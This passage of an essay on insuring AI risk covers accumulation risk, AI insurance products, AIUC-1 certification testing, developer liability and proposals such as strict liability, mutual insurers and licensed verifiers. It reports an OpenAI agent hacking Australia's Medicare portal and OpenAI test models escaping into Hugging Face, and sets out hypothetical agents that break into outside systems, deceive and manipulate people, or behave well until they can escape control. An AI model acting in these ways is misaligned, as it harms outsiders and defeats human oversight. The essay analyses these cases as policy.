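| Maximum possible loss | A worst case it can afford | One failure may disrupt many services or last a long time | Yes |
| Average loss | Claims of moderate size | False information and fines can be very expensive | Yes |
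| Frequency | Enough similar losses to estimate a rate | Records are few and uses vary | No |
| Information | Customers who know little more about the risk than it does | It can't easily check how customers manage their AI | Yes |
| Premium | A price that covers claims and that customers can afford | Uncertainty raises the price, especially for small firms | No |
| Limit | A maximum payment that customers find useful | Insurers hesitate to offer high limits | No |
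| Public policy | Cover that society accepts | Some uses produce harmful or biased content | No |
| Law | Cover that is legal, under settled rules | Copyright, liability and AI laws keep changing | No |

CSIS replaces average loss with frequency in its list of key judgments, but agrees with Jia and colleagues in its later discussion. The Geneva Association calls its ratings subjective and open to debate.

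The three violations differ in how easily an insurer can deal with them. An insurer can solve the problem of maximum loss by setting a limit on each policy. If the retailer's policy has a limit of $10 million, a $50 million leak costs the insurer $10 million.

The average loss is harder to fix, but it may look worse than it is because the rating covers all uses of generative AI together. An insurer that covered only retailers' AI customer service agents would face a much narrower range of losses and could estimate their average sooner.

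CSIS considers the information gap the most fundamental problem, with good reason. In mid-2025 the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers in the London market, surveyed 144 participants about AI. It warned that most answers were opinions rather than data, because insurers collected little information about customers' use of AI. Without that information, an insurer could reasonably put the retailer's yearly chance of a $10 million leak anywhere from 1% to 5%, or expected claims of $100,000 to $500,000. If it charges for the top of that range, a retailer that believes the chance is 2% would pay $500,000 to avoid an average loss of $200,000, so careful retailers would probably refuse.

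In a Geneva Association survey of 600 people who make insurance decisions for companies in six countries, more than 90% saw a need for cover against generative AI risks, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it. The Association found this willingness surprisingly high and advised caution, because respondents didn't actually have to pay. More than 60% of medium-sized and large companies believed they were already covered. Many of them were probably relying on silent cover without knowing it.

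### One fault and thousands of claims

A limit on each policy doesn't protect an insurer if a single cause produces claims from many customers at once. This is accumulation risk, and AI makes it severe because many companies use the same few models.

Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 retailers a policy with a $1 million limit, and each retailer has a 1% yearly chance of claiming the full amount. The insurer will pay $10 million in an average year. If the claims are independent, it can be 99.5% sure of paying no more than about $19 million in any one year.

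Now suppose that all 1,000 retailers use the same model, and that the only danger is a fault that would hit them all at once, with a 1% chance of happening each year. The insurer's average yearly cost is still $10 million, but it pays nothing unless the fault occurs, and then it pays $1 billion. If it collected $15 million a year in premiums, it would need 67 years without a claim to save that much. Selling more policies doesn't help, since another 1,000 customers using the model would double the worst loss to $2 billion.

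Kevin Kalinich of Aon told the Financial Times that insurers can't afford a mistake by one AI provider that turns into 1,000 or 10,000 losses. Reinsurers, which insure insurance companies, can absorb a bad year at one insurer, but they may also have sold cover to all the others. Governments have stepped in as a last resort for some risks of this kind, such as terrorism.

CSIS argues that AI carries more accumulation risk, the risk of one fault causing many claims at once, than cyber does, because a breach at one company doesn't automatically spread to others with the same software. But it also cites the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, when a security company's faulty update crashed computers at businesses around the world. Ordinary software therefore carries accumulation risk too, and companies can still buy cyber insurance. Insurers manage the risk partly by capping how much cover they sell.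 They could do the same for AI, although customers would then have trouble buying enough.

Customers' own safeguards also affect how much damage a fault does. If an update made a popular model approve every refund request, a retailer whose payment system requires an employee to approve each refund would lose little, while one that relies on instructions to the agent could lose a great deal before anyone noticed. An insurer worried about accumulation therefore has a particular reason to require safeguards that work whatever the model does. It would need most of its customers to have them, because one careful retailer barely reduces the insurer's worst-case loss.

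### What insurers sell

Some companies sell affirmative cover, meaning policies that list the AI risks they cover. The next table draws on CSIS, the Geneva Association and Fortune's account of AIUC's launch (2025).

| Seller | When the policy pays | Reported limit or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | The AI system performs worse than an agreed target | Munich Re's experts examine the system and base the price on its error rate |
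| Armilla | Poor performance, false outputs or breaches of regulations lead to legal costs or damages | Up to $25 million |
| Testudo | Someone brings a legal claim over the company's generative AI | Aimed at medium-sized and large companies |
| CFC | AI causes a loss under one of seven kinds of CFC policy | Written into existing products since June 2026 |
| AIUC | An AI agent causes harm, e.g. by exposing personal data | Up to $50 million, linked to a safety certificate |

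The event that triggers payment affects safety as well as the retailer's finances. If a policy pays only when somebody sues, the insurer loses nothing when the customer with the kettle gives up, so it has no financial reason to find out how often that happens. Munich Re's policies can pay for the insured company's own losses without a legal claim, so errors can cost the insurer money even if nobody complains.

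Suppose Munich Re agreed to pay the retailer $40 for every materially wrong conversation above 1% of the total. If the error rate reached 1.5%, the agent would get 15,000 of every million conversations wrong, and the insurer would pay $200,000 for the 5,000 above the threshold. The insurer would want to test the agent before signing and to know about every new version. It would also want an independent party to count the errors, since the retailer would now profit from finding more. The money would go to the retailer, which could choose whether to compensate the customers who were misled.

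Policies can also leave out the companies most likely to need them. In October 2024, AXA XL added generative AI to a cyber policy, covering losses from causes such as poisoned training data. This mainly helps companies that develop and run their own models, and may not help one that uses another company's service, as the retailer does. Insurers find it easier to assess a model's owner, who can show them how it was trained and tested.

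Existing insurers are starting to ask about AI governance too, and Beazley, which sells cyber insurance, now does so as a condition of cover. A questionnaire is a weak test, as cyber insurers learned when applicants wrongly answered "yes" to questions about multi-factor authentication.

Even $50 million may be too little for a large company. Trout and colleagues think insurers could offer limits in the billions by 2030, but only if the industry shares incident data and builds common standards, disaster models and monitoring. They believe AI is now becoming harder to insure because agents' abilities are growing faster than their reliability.

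### From a test to a policy

AIUC has made the most developed attempt to tie insurance to testing. It wrote AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, and sells insurance to companies whose agents meet it. A guide from ElevenLabs, a certified company that makes AI voice agents, lists the standard's 51 requirements in six areas, including security, safety and reliability.

Certification begins when the company and its auditor define which agent they are assessing and review how it is built, according to Sensiba, an audit firm that sells the service. The auditor gathers evidence that the company meets the requirements. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, testers then try to make the agent leak data, misuse its tools or produce harmful output, and a full audit follows. AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter between annual audits.

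ElevenLabs was the first voice AI company to be both certified and insured in this way. It announced that its agents went through 5,835 tests across 14 kinds of risk, with scenarios based on real failures. That is far more evidence than a questionnaire provides, but it averages about 417 tests for each kind of risk. If the agents passed every test for one kind, AIUC could be 95% confident that they would fail fewer than about 0.7% of similar tests. That failure rate might be acceptable for misstating opening hours but much too high for leaking personal data.

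The price of the insurance is supposed to reflect the test results. Fortune reports that AIUC compares this to cheaper car insurance for safer cars. Car insurers can look up how much each car model costs them in claims, but AIUC has to guess how a test score translates into losses until enough of its customers have made claims.

In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security executive Lenny Zeltser points out that AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. The company seeking a certificate also chooses its auditor and decides which agent to submit. Zeltser compares this arrangement to the credit rating agencies that took money from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if a certified agent caused losses.

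Hartford had the same combination of roles when it inspected and insured boilers, and it had to pay if its inspector passed a bad one. The combination is therefore not by itself a good reason to dismiss AIUC-1. How much AIUC would lose from a poor decision matters more. A buyer may trust a certificate when no policy covers the resulting harm, and then AIUC's insurance business loses nothing. An AI company could also submit one system for testing and run another, which Hartford's customers couldn't do with a boiler.

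The retailer should check that a certificate covers the agent it would use. An agent that was safe when it only answered questions in a test may be dangerous once it can issue refunds. Zeltser recommends asking which tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and requesting the latest quarterly results.

The developer's contract also caps its liability to the retailer. Even with $50 million of insurance, the developer may owe only a year's fees after a leak, and its insurer would pay no more than that. To recover more, the retailer would have to negotiate a higher cap or get itself named as an insured party in the developer's policy.

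### How developers insure themselves

The largest developers have trouble buying enough insurance for themselves. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks through Aon. CSIS, which recounts the report, notes that OpenAI faces claims worth billions. Anthropic's settlement with authors was five times OpenAI's reported cover.

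Both companies have reportedly explored setting up a captive, a subsidiary that insures its parent. Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captives for other technology risks. A captive can organise a company's reserves and buy reinsurance, but any loss the reinsurance doesn't cover still falls on the parent's shareholders.

A developer that insures itself through a captive, an insurer it owns, bears its own losses and so has more reason to prevent them than one with generous outside insurance. But a captive is unlikely to examine its parent as sceptically as an outside insurer would, and it has little power to refuse cover. If the captive and its parent can't pay for a disaster, the victims bear the remaining losses.

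### Does losing insurance stop companies from using AI?

Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from $1.4 billion to $17 billion in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to its securities filing of November 2, while insurance exclusions for AI were spreading. CSIS argues that losing insurance amounts to a ban for many businesses. If that is right, the exclusions should have slowed sales of AI.

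This is weaker evidence against CSIS than it looks. Many policies had not yet come up for renewal, and CSIS itself says there is general agreement that existing policies cover AI. Companies that wrongly believed they were insured would have had no reason to hold back. Sales might also have grown faster without the exclusions, and much of the growth could have come from uses that rarely lead to liability claims.

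The developers are a better counterexample. OpenAI and Anthropic have kept operating with insurance that covers far less than the claims against them, because they can pay large losses themselves and investors accept the risk. Most small companies also use computers without cyber insurance.

CSIS's claim is most convincing where someone checks for insurance before business can go ahead, as ports do with oil tankers. Large customers often demand proof of insurance from suppliers, so a small company that sells a medical AI agent to hospitals could lose all its sales if its professional liability policy excluded AI. Even a strict customer may miss an AI exclusion, because proof of general liability insurance doesn't necessarily show one.

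A fairer test would be to follow similar companies, some with new exclusions and some without, through their next renewals and record which dropped, delayed or restricted an AI system. The most useful companies to follow would be those whose contracts require them to carry insurance.

### Has AI insurance made anything safer?

There is still very little public evidence that AI insurance changes how companies use AI. ElevenLabs submitted its agents to thousands of tests before getting its policy, which shows that a company will accept close scrutiny in return for a certificate and cover. But it may have wanted the certificate mainly to reassure large customers, and it might have run similar tests anyway. To attribute an improvement to the insurance, we would need to know which failures the testers found, what ElevenLabs changed as a result, and whether the agents then did better.

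Establishing whether insured AI systems cause less harm is harder still. AIUC, Testudo and CFC have not sold AI cover long enough to learn much from claims. Munich Re has sold its performance cover since 2018 and should have the best records. It could compare the error rates of insured systems before and after its experts examined them. It could also compare insured systems with those whose owners applied but didn't buy a policy, although those owners may differ in other ways.

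The retailer's engineer may not have to wait for that research. She could ask an insurer for two quotes for the agent, one with reviewers and one without. A lower quote with reviewers, or a refusal to cover the agent without them, would give her colleagues an outside opinion on the safeguard she has been recommending. If the quotes are the same, the insurer may have decided that reviewers don't help, or it may have no way to tell, and she should ask which.

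## Which safety concerns cannot be put in a buyer's terms?

An insurer's quote for the retailer's agent would reflect only the losses the retailer might have to pay. An AI system can also harm people who have no dealings with its buyer, or do more damage than any company could pay for. The engineer would struggle to fit such harms into a business case.

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent hacked the Medicare Statistics Portal, which holds figures on Australia's public health insurance, and opened public and non-public files, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026). The agent was carrying out a health research task at the time (*OpenAI agent hacks government health portal*, Health Tech World, 2026). The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor but said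 OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal the breach (*Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*, Kobie, 2026). *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) later described emails and texts that revealed delays and worries in Canberra.

The government was not a party to the research task, so it had no contract in which to demand an approval step or prompt notice of incidents. Suppose a company that wants an agent for health research hears about the breach. Its lawyers would expect a small claim at most, because the damage was minor. Its head of operations might be impressed, since an agent that gets past a barrier finishes more tasks than one that stops. The company would still be wrong to let its agent break into other people's computers, but the engineer could do little to show this by arguing about liability and reliability.

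The delay weakened the liability argument further, because a victim who doesn't know about a break-in can't sue over it. The Australian government didn't learn of the break-in for about three months.

### Which accidents do markets discipline?

Trout proposes a two-step way to judge whether insurance would reduce a given kind of harm. His employer, the AI insurer AIUC, did not fund the research.

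The first step is to look for distortions, meaning reasons a company takes less care than it should. It may be unable to pay for the damage it could cause. Competitors may copy its safety research for free. Its customers may be unable to tell a safe product from a dangerous one. Its executives may be overconfident or expect the government to rescue them. Without such a distortion, insurance has nothing to correct and may only make the company more careless.

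The second step is to ask whether insurers are able to correct the distortion and have a motive to do so. An insurer with a few large customers in one industry can afford to employ specialists and inspect each customer, while one with thousands of small customers will probably send them a form instead. People in the industry told Trout that policies with limits above about $100 million get far more attention than others. Insurers have less motive when a competitor could get most of the benefit, as in California's home insurance.

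Trout also separates accidents that hurt a product's customers from accidents that hurt other people. The examples in the table are his.

| | Hurts customers | Hurts other people |
|---|---|---|
| Small and frequent | A user follows bad advice from an AI model | A model reproduces someone's copyrighted work |
| Rare, and costing over $100 million | A coding agent adds a bug that shuts down a major technology platform | A model escapes while its developer is testing it and commits several major cybercrimes |

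Customers who get bad advice may switch to another model, so a developer has a commercial reason to improve even if nobody sues. Trout thinks insurers can add relatively little there. He sees the most room for them to help with rare, very large accidents that hurt outsiders, because people who never bought the product can't punish the developer by leaving, and executives tend to neglect dangers they have never experienced. His example of an escaped model dates from December 2025. Seven months later, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in much the same way, as SBS's *'Literally terrifying'* reports.

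The customer with the faulty kettle doesn't fit neatly into either category. She is the retailer's customer but not the developer's, and she can't punish either company if she never learns that the answer was false.

Trout's conclusions do not all favour his employer, AIUC. The company and its competitors mostly cover small and medium-sized accidents that hurt customers, and he thinks this market works well enough that a law requiring such insurance would be hard to justify.

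### When the damage is larger than the company

Suppose an AI developer is worth $10 billion. If its system does $10 billion of damage and a court makes it pay, it loses everything. If the damage is $1 trillion instead, the developer still loses only $10 billion, and the remaining $990 billion falls on the victims or the government. The developer is judgment-proof, meaning it can't pay the damages a court could award, so liability for the other $990 billion can't deter it.

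Suppose the $1 trillion disaster has a one in 1,000 chance of happening each year. The expected loss is $1 billion a year, but the developer's share is only $10 million. A safeguard that costs $50 million a year and halves the chance of the disaster would prevent $500 million of expected damage a year but save the developer only $5 million, so an honest business case could not justify it. A safeguard that reduced the damage from $1 trillion to $100 billion would save the developer nothing.

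Trout cites studies of oil drilling and other polluting industries that found strong evidence of this effect, and some evidence that compulsory insurance helps. But he doubts that the effect is the main problem at the largest AI developers, which reverses his earlier view. He estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each have net assets in the hundreds of billions, so they could pay that much themselves. Start-ups are more likely to be judgment-proof, although his figures are already out of date. He put Anthropic's annualised revenue at about $2 billion, and the company took in more than eight times that in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

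This conclusion depends on the size of the disaster. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, the law professor Gabriel Weil (2026) cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and he thinks an AI catastrophe could cost as much or more. Every company on Trout's list would be judgment-proof against a loss that large. So Trout can be right about a $20 billion accident and Weil about a catastrophe.

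Trout has another reason to look beyond judgment-proofness. He doubts that the heads of OpenAI or xAI would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents, because they believe they are in a race that will decide humanity's future. If he is right, even a strong business case for safety will have little effect on them.

### Making developers pay for near misses

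No court can collect $1 trillion from a bankrupt company, so Weil proposes in *Your AI Breaks It?* that courts act before a disaster that large happens. He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it manipulates people into taking part, and some of them suffer terrible side effects and sue. Ordinary damages would compensate them for their injuries. Weil would add punitive damages because the case showed that the system would deceive and coerce people against its makers' wishes, and a more cautious system with the same tendencies might have waited for a chance to do something much worse.

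The extra damages would reflect the catastrophe that the developer risked. If there are 1,000 near misses for every $1 trillion disaster, a court could charge $1 billion for each near miss, which the $10 billion developer could pay. If there are only ten, the court would have to charge $100 billion for each, and the developer would be judgment-proof again. Weil gives the same two ratios and accepts that his proposal works poorly for dangers that rarely give a warning.

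Courts would also have to estimate the chance and size of a disaster that never happened, and Weil says researchers still need to develop methods for this. The proposal could give developers a stronger reason to hide near misses. The Medicare breach did little direct damage, so OpenAI risked little ordinary liability by disclosing it. If disclosure could lead to a billion-dollar award, a developer might wait even longer than three months to disclose a breach, unless the law also punished concealment.

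Weil also wants to change when developers are liable. In a negligence case, he argues, a court asks whether a driver was speeding or drunk, not whether the trip was worth the danger to everyone else. In a case against an AI developer, it would probably ask whether the developer ran the usual safety tests, not whether it should have released the model. Weil would apply strict liability, which would make developers pay for foreseeable harm even if they were careful, as it does for people who blast with dynamite or keep tigers.

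### Harms that nobody can sue over

Even a perfect liability rule would leave out some safety concerns. Suppose a new way of detecting deception in AI models costs $100 million to develop and would save each of ten developers $20 million in damages. The total savings would be twice the cost, but no single developer would pay for the research, because the other nine could use the results for free. In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) concludes that such research needs prizes, public subsidies or philanthropy. A buyer has even less reason than a developer to fund it, since the buyer's share of the benefit would be tiny.

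Other harms have no clear victim or no clear cause. Weil doubts that anyone could successfully sue over election misinformation spread by AI. He also describes a developer that publishes details of its model, which helps slower competitors catch up and makes the leaders rush. If one of the leaders then causes an accident, the developer that published the details has added to the danger, but nobody could realistically hold it liable. Governments are often immune from lawsuits, and Weil expects officials to respond more to politics than to damages anyway.

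Some injuries also appear too late for liability to encourage care. Trout's example is asbestos, which workers inhaled in the 1950s and 1960s, decades before the large lawsuits. By then the company may have closed, and the manager who saved money on ventilation will have left.

### What the buyer's terms do to the concern

The engineer's tables have rows for wrong answers and one large leak, but none for an agent that breaks into a delivery company's computers to find out where a parcel is. She left that out because she had no figures for it and the retailer would probably lose little from it. If her colleagues treat the tables as a full list of the agent's dangers, nobody at the retailer will look for break-ins.

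Insurers and lawyers also narrow the concern, because they write their policies and contracts around losses that people can claim for, such as errors, data leaks and copyright infringement. These are real harms, but a company could manage all of them well and still have an agent that breaks into other people's systems.

One survey suggests that defining safety more broadly can also make it seem less urgent. About 70% of the machine learning researchers who answered wanted safety research to have "more" or "much more" priority. One version of the question included work on everyday problems, such as biased decisions, among its examples of safety research. The total barely changed in that version, but fewer people chose "much more". Trout takes this as a sign that catastrophic risks are especially neglected, though the survey measured researchers' opinions rather than companies' spending.

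Evidence of safety can also weaken once a certificate wins a contract or a discount, because a company then has a reason to get the certificate as cheaply as possible. Weil makes this argument against SB 813, a failed California bill that would have protected developers from some lawsuits if they met a private body's standards. A developer with that protection would have much less reason to fix a danger that the standards leave out. Putting a price on a concern may also displace the sense of duty behind it, as may have happened when daycare centers in Haifa fined parents for picking up their children late.

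Trout thinks insurance fails worst when companies reduce their liability without reducing harm, as has happened with discrimination lawsuits. Both he and Weil favour strict liability, which Trout argues gives companies fewer ways to do this. If a developer has to pay whether or not it was careful, signed checklists won't save it money, so it has more reason to prevent accidents. It could still save money by hiding that its system caused one.

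### Do ordinary fixes help with larger dangers?

A reasonable reply is Weil's argument that largely the same precautions reduce insurable losses and catastrophic risk. These precautions are better protection against model theft, stronger containment during tests, and closer monitoring of agents. He cites as evidence the Hugging Face breach, which involved weakened safeguards and a failure of containment, and he expects the gravest disasters to start with the same failures.

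The breach is good evidence that a failure of this kind can hurt an outsider today, but weaker evidence that pressure from buyers or insurers would have prevented it. One incident can't show how much the two kinds of precaution overlap, and the models that escaped had no buyers because OpenAI was still testing them.

The overlap also depends on which ordinary failure a company fixes. A payment system that blocks unapproved refunds would also stop a deceptive agent from paying them. Giving the agent a clearer returns policy would reduce its wrong answers but make it no easier to contain. The engineer could therefore serve both purposes by recommending controls that work whatever the model does, even where a cheaper fix would remove the same number of errors.

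Trout gives a reason to expect that customer demand won't address every safety concern. Customers notice when a model states falsehoods, so developers already compete to reduce them, but developers gain much less from preventing a disaster that customers have never seen. Weil's own clinical trial example points to another concern that customer demand could miss. A system that behaved well until it had a chance to escape human control would pass tests for ordinary failures and might have an excellent record with customers.

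Developers' incident records would provide better evidence. The reply would be much stronger if they showed that tools built to satisfy customers, such as action logs and approval steps, were regularly the first to detect serious attempts to escape or deceive.

### Who would pay under the proposed repairs?

The next table returns to the $10 billion developer whose system does $1 trillion of damage. It assumes that insurance covers $20 billion and that shared liability would make other developers pay up to $200 billion more.

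| Arrangement | The developer pays | Outside insurers pay | Other developers pay | Left for victims and government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary liability | $10 billion | $0 | $0 | $990 billion |
| Licensed verifier | $10 billion | $0 | $0 | $990 billion |
| Compulsory insurance | $10 billion | $20 billion | $0 | $970 billion |
| Insurer owned by the developers | $10 billion | $0 | $20 billion | $970 billion |
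| The same, with shared liability | $10 billion | $0 | $220 billion | $770 billion |

Compulsory insurance would give the insurer, as well as the developer, a reason to prevent the disaster. If the premium tracked the risk, the $50 million safeguard would save the developer $15 million a year instead of $5 million, which is still too little to pay for it. Weil accepts that the worst catastrophes would cost more than insurers could pay, so for those an insurer would have no more at stake than a paid auditor. He would also require insurers to publish their risk assessments and hold them liable for any that are false.

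Trout expects a law requiring many companies to buy about $100 million of cover to achieve little, because insurers would exclude catastrophes if they could and the largest developers would use captives. He would instead require only the few leading developers to buy at least $2 billion of non-captive cover for named catastrophes that insurers normally exclude. From conversations with insurers, he estimates that a few hundred million dollars of cover might cost 6–10% of the limit each year, or $18–30 million for $300 million of cover. He thinks nobody would sell much more than $500 million of cover unless the government stepped in.

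Requiring insurance also doesn't help if the law never makes the developer pay. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, point out that insurers base their prices on their customers' liability. If a new law protected developers from lawsuits by outsiders, their insurers would have no reason to charge for harm to outsiders.

### Lessons from nuclear power

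Trout would prefer the developers to form a mutual insurer, as the New England mill owners did. His main precedent is American nuclear power. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, although its operator had liability insurance from a conventional insurer. Plant owners realised that one careless company could ruin them all, so they founded an institute to inspect one another's plants. Their mutual insurer now requires membership of the institute and uses its inspections to set premiums. Trout considers this an unusually successful case of an industry regulating itself, but adds that it relied on a federal regulator that could revoke licences.

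A mutual could also pay for shared research that no single developer would fund. But its members might protect one another instead of the public. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer and embarrassing evidence began to emerge, other plant owners pressed the two sides to settle. AI developers would also have to inspect their direct competitors.

The Price-Anderson Act, the 1957 nuclear liability law, combined private insurance with a government backstop and a cap on liability. Since a 1975 amendment, every operator has had to contribute if an accident at any plant costs more than that plant's insurance covers. A similar rule for AI would give developers a reason to watch one another. In the example, the other developers would together save $110 million a year if the careless one installed the $50 million safeguard, so they could afford to buy it for that developer.

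Weil likes the shared payments but not the cap, which he thinks makes sense for compensating victims but not for preventing a catastrophe. Trout criticises the law for charging operators almost the same amount regardless of their risk. He also notes that the operators formed their mutual only after Three Mile Island, four years after they became liable for one another's accidents. They owed nothing under that rule until an accident happened, so the liability may have been easy to ignore.

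CSIS wants Congress to prepare a layered backstop of this kind for AI. A public backstop mostly changes the last column of the table, by moving losses from victims to taxpayers. This could matter enormously to the victims, and it could persuade insurers to cover smaller losses. But the backstop would give risky developers no new reason to be careful unless the government charged them more.

### Licensed verifiers

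Under another proposal, governments would license private verifiers to check whether developers meet safety goals set by law. Connecticut passed a law in spring 2026 creating a pilot scheme with up to five verifiers. Their certificates will help a company in court but won't fully protect it. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in Congress in July, would make the largest developers hire such verifiers. It had not become law by early December.

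Weil objects that developers would usually choose and pay the verifier, which would then have a reason to be lenient. The government could revoke a lenient verifier's licence, but it would need expertise to recognise the leniency, and it was relying on verifiers because it lacked that expertise. He prefers the early model of Underwriters Laboratories, which began testing electrical equipment in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who lost money when buildings burned. Manufacturers now pay for its tests, but he thinks this still works because the people who buy an appliance are usually the ones it could hurt, which would not be true of an AI agent that hacks a stranger.

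CSIS supports licensed verifiers because insurers could use their findings. The verifier could supply the expertise, and the insurer could bear the loss if a finding was wrong. But CSIS is also somewhat uncomfortable letting private insurers set public safety standards, since nobody elects them and they don't have to consider losses other than their own. Trout also worries that effective private regulation could keep the government from developing its own expertise.

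Direct regulation, which Schwarcz and Wolff prefer, would have had a clear advantage over insurance in the Medicare case. If there had been a legal duty to report the breach promptly, the Australian government could have learned of it in June. Insurance might have paid the government's costs, but only once the government knew about the breach.
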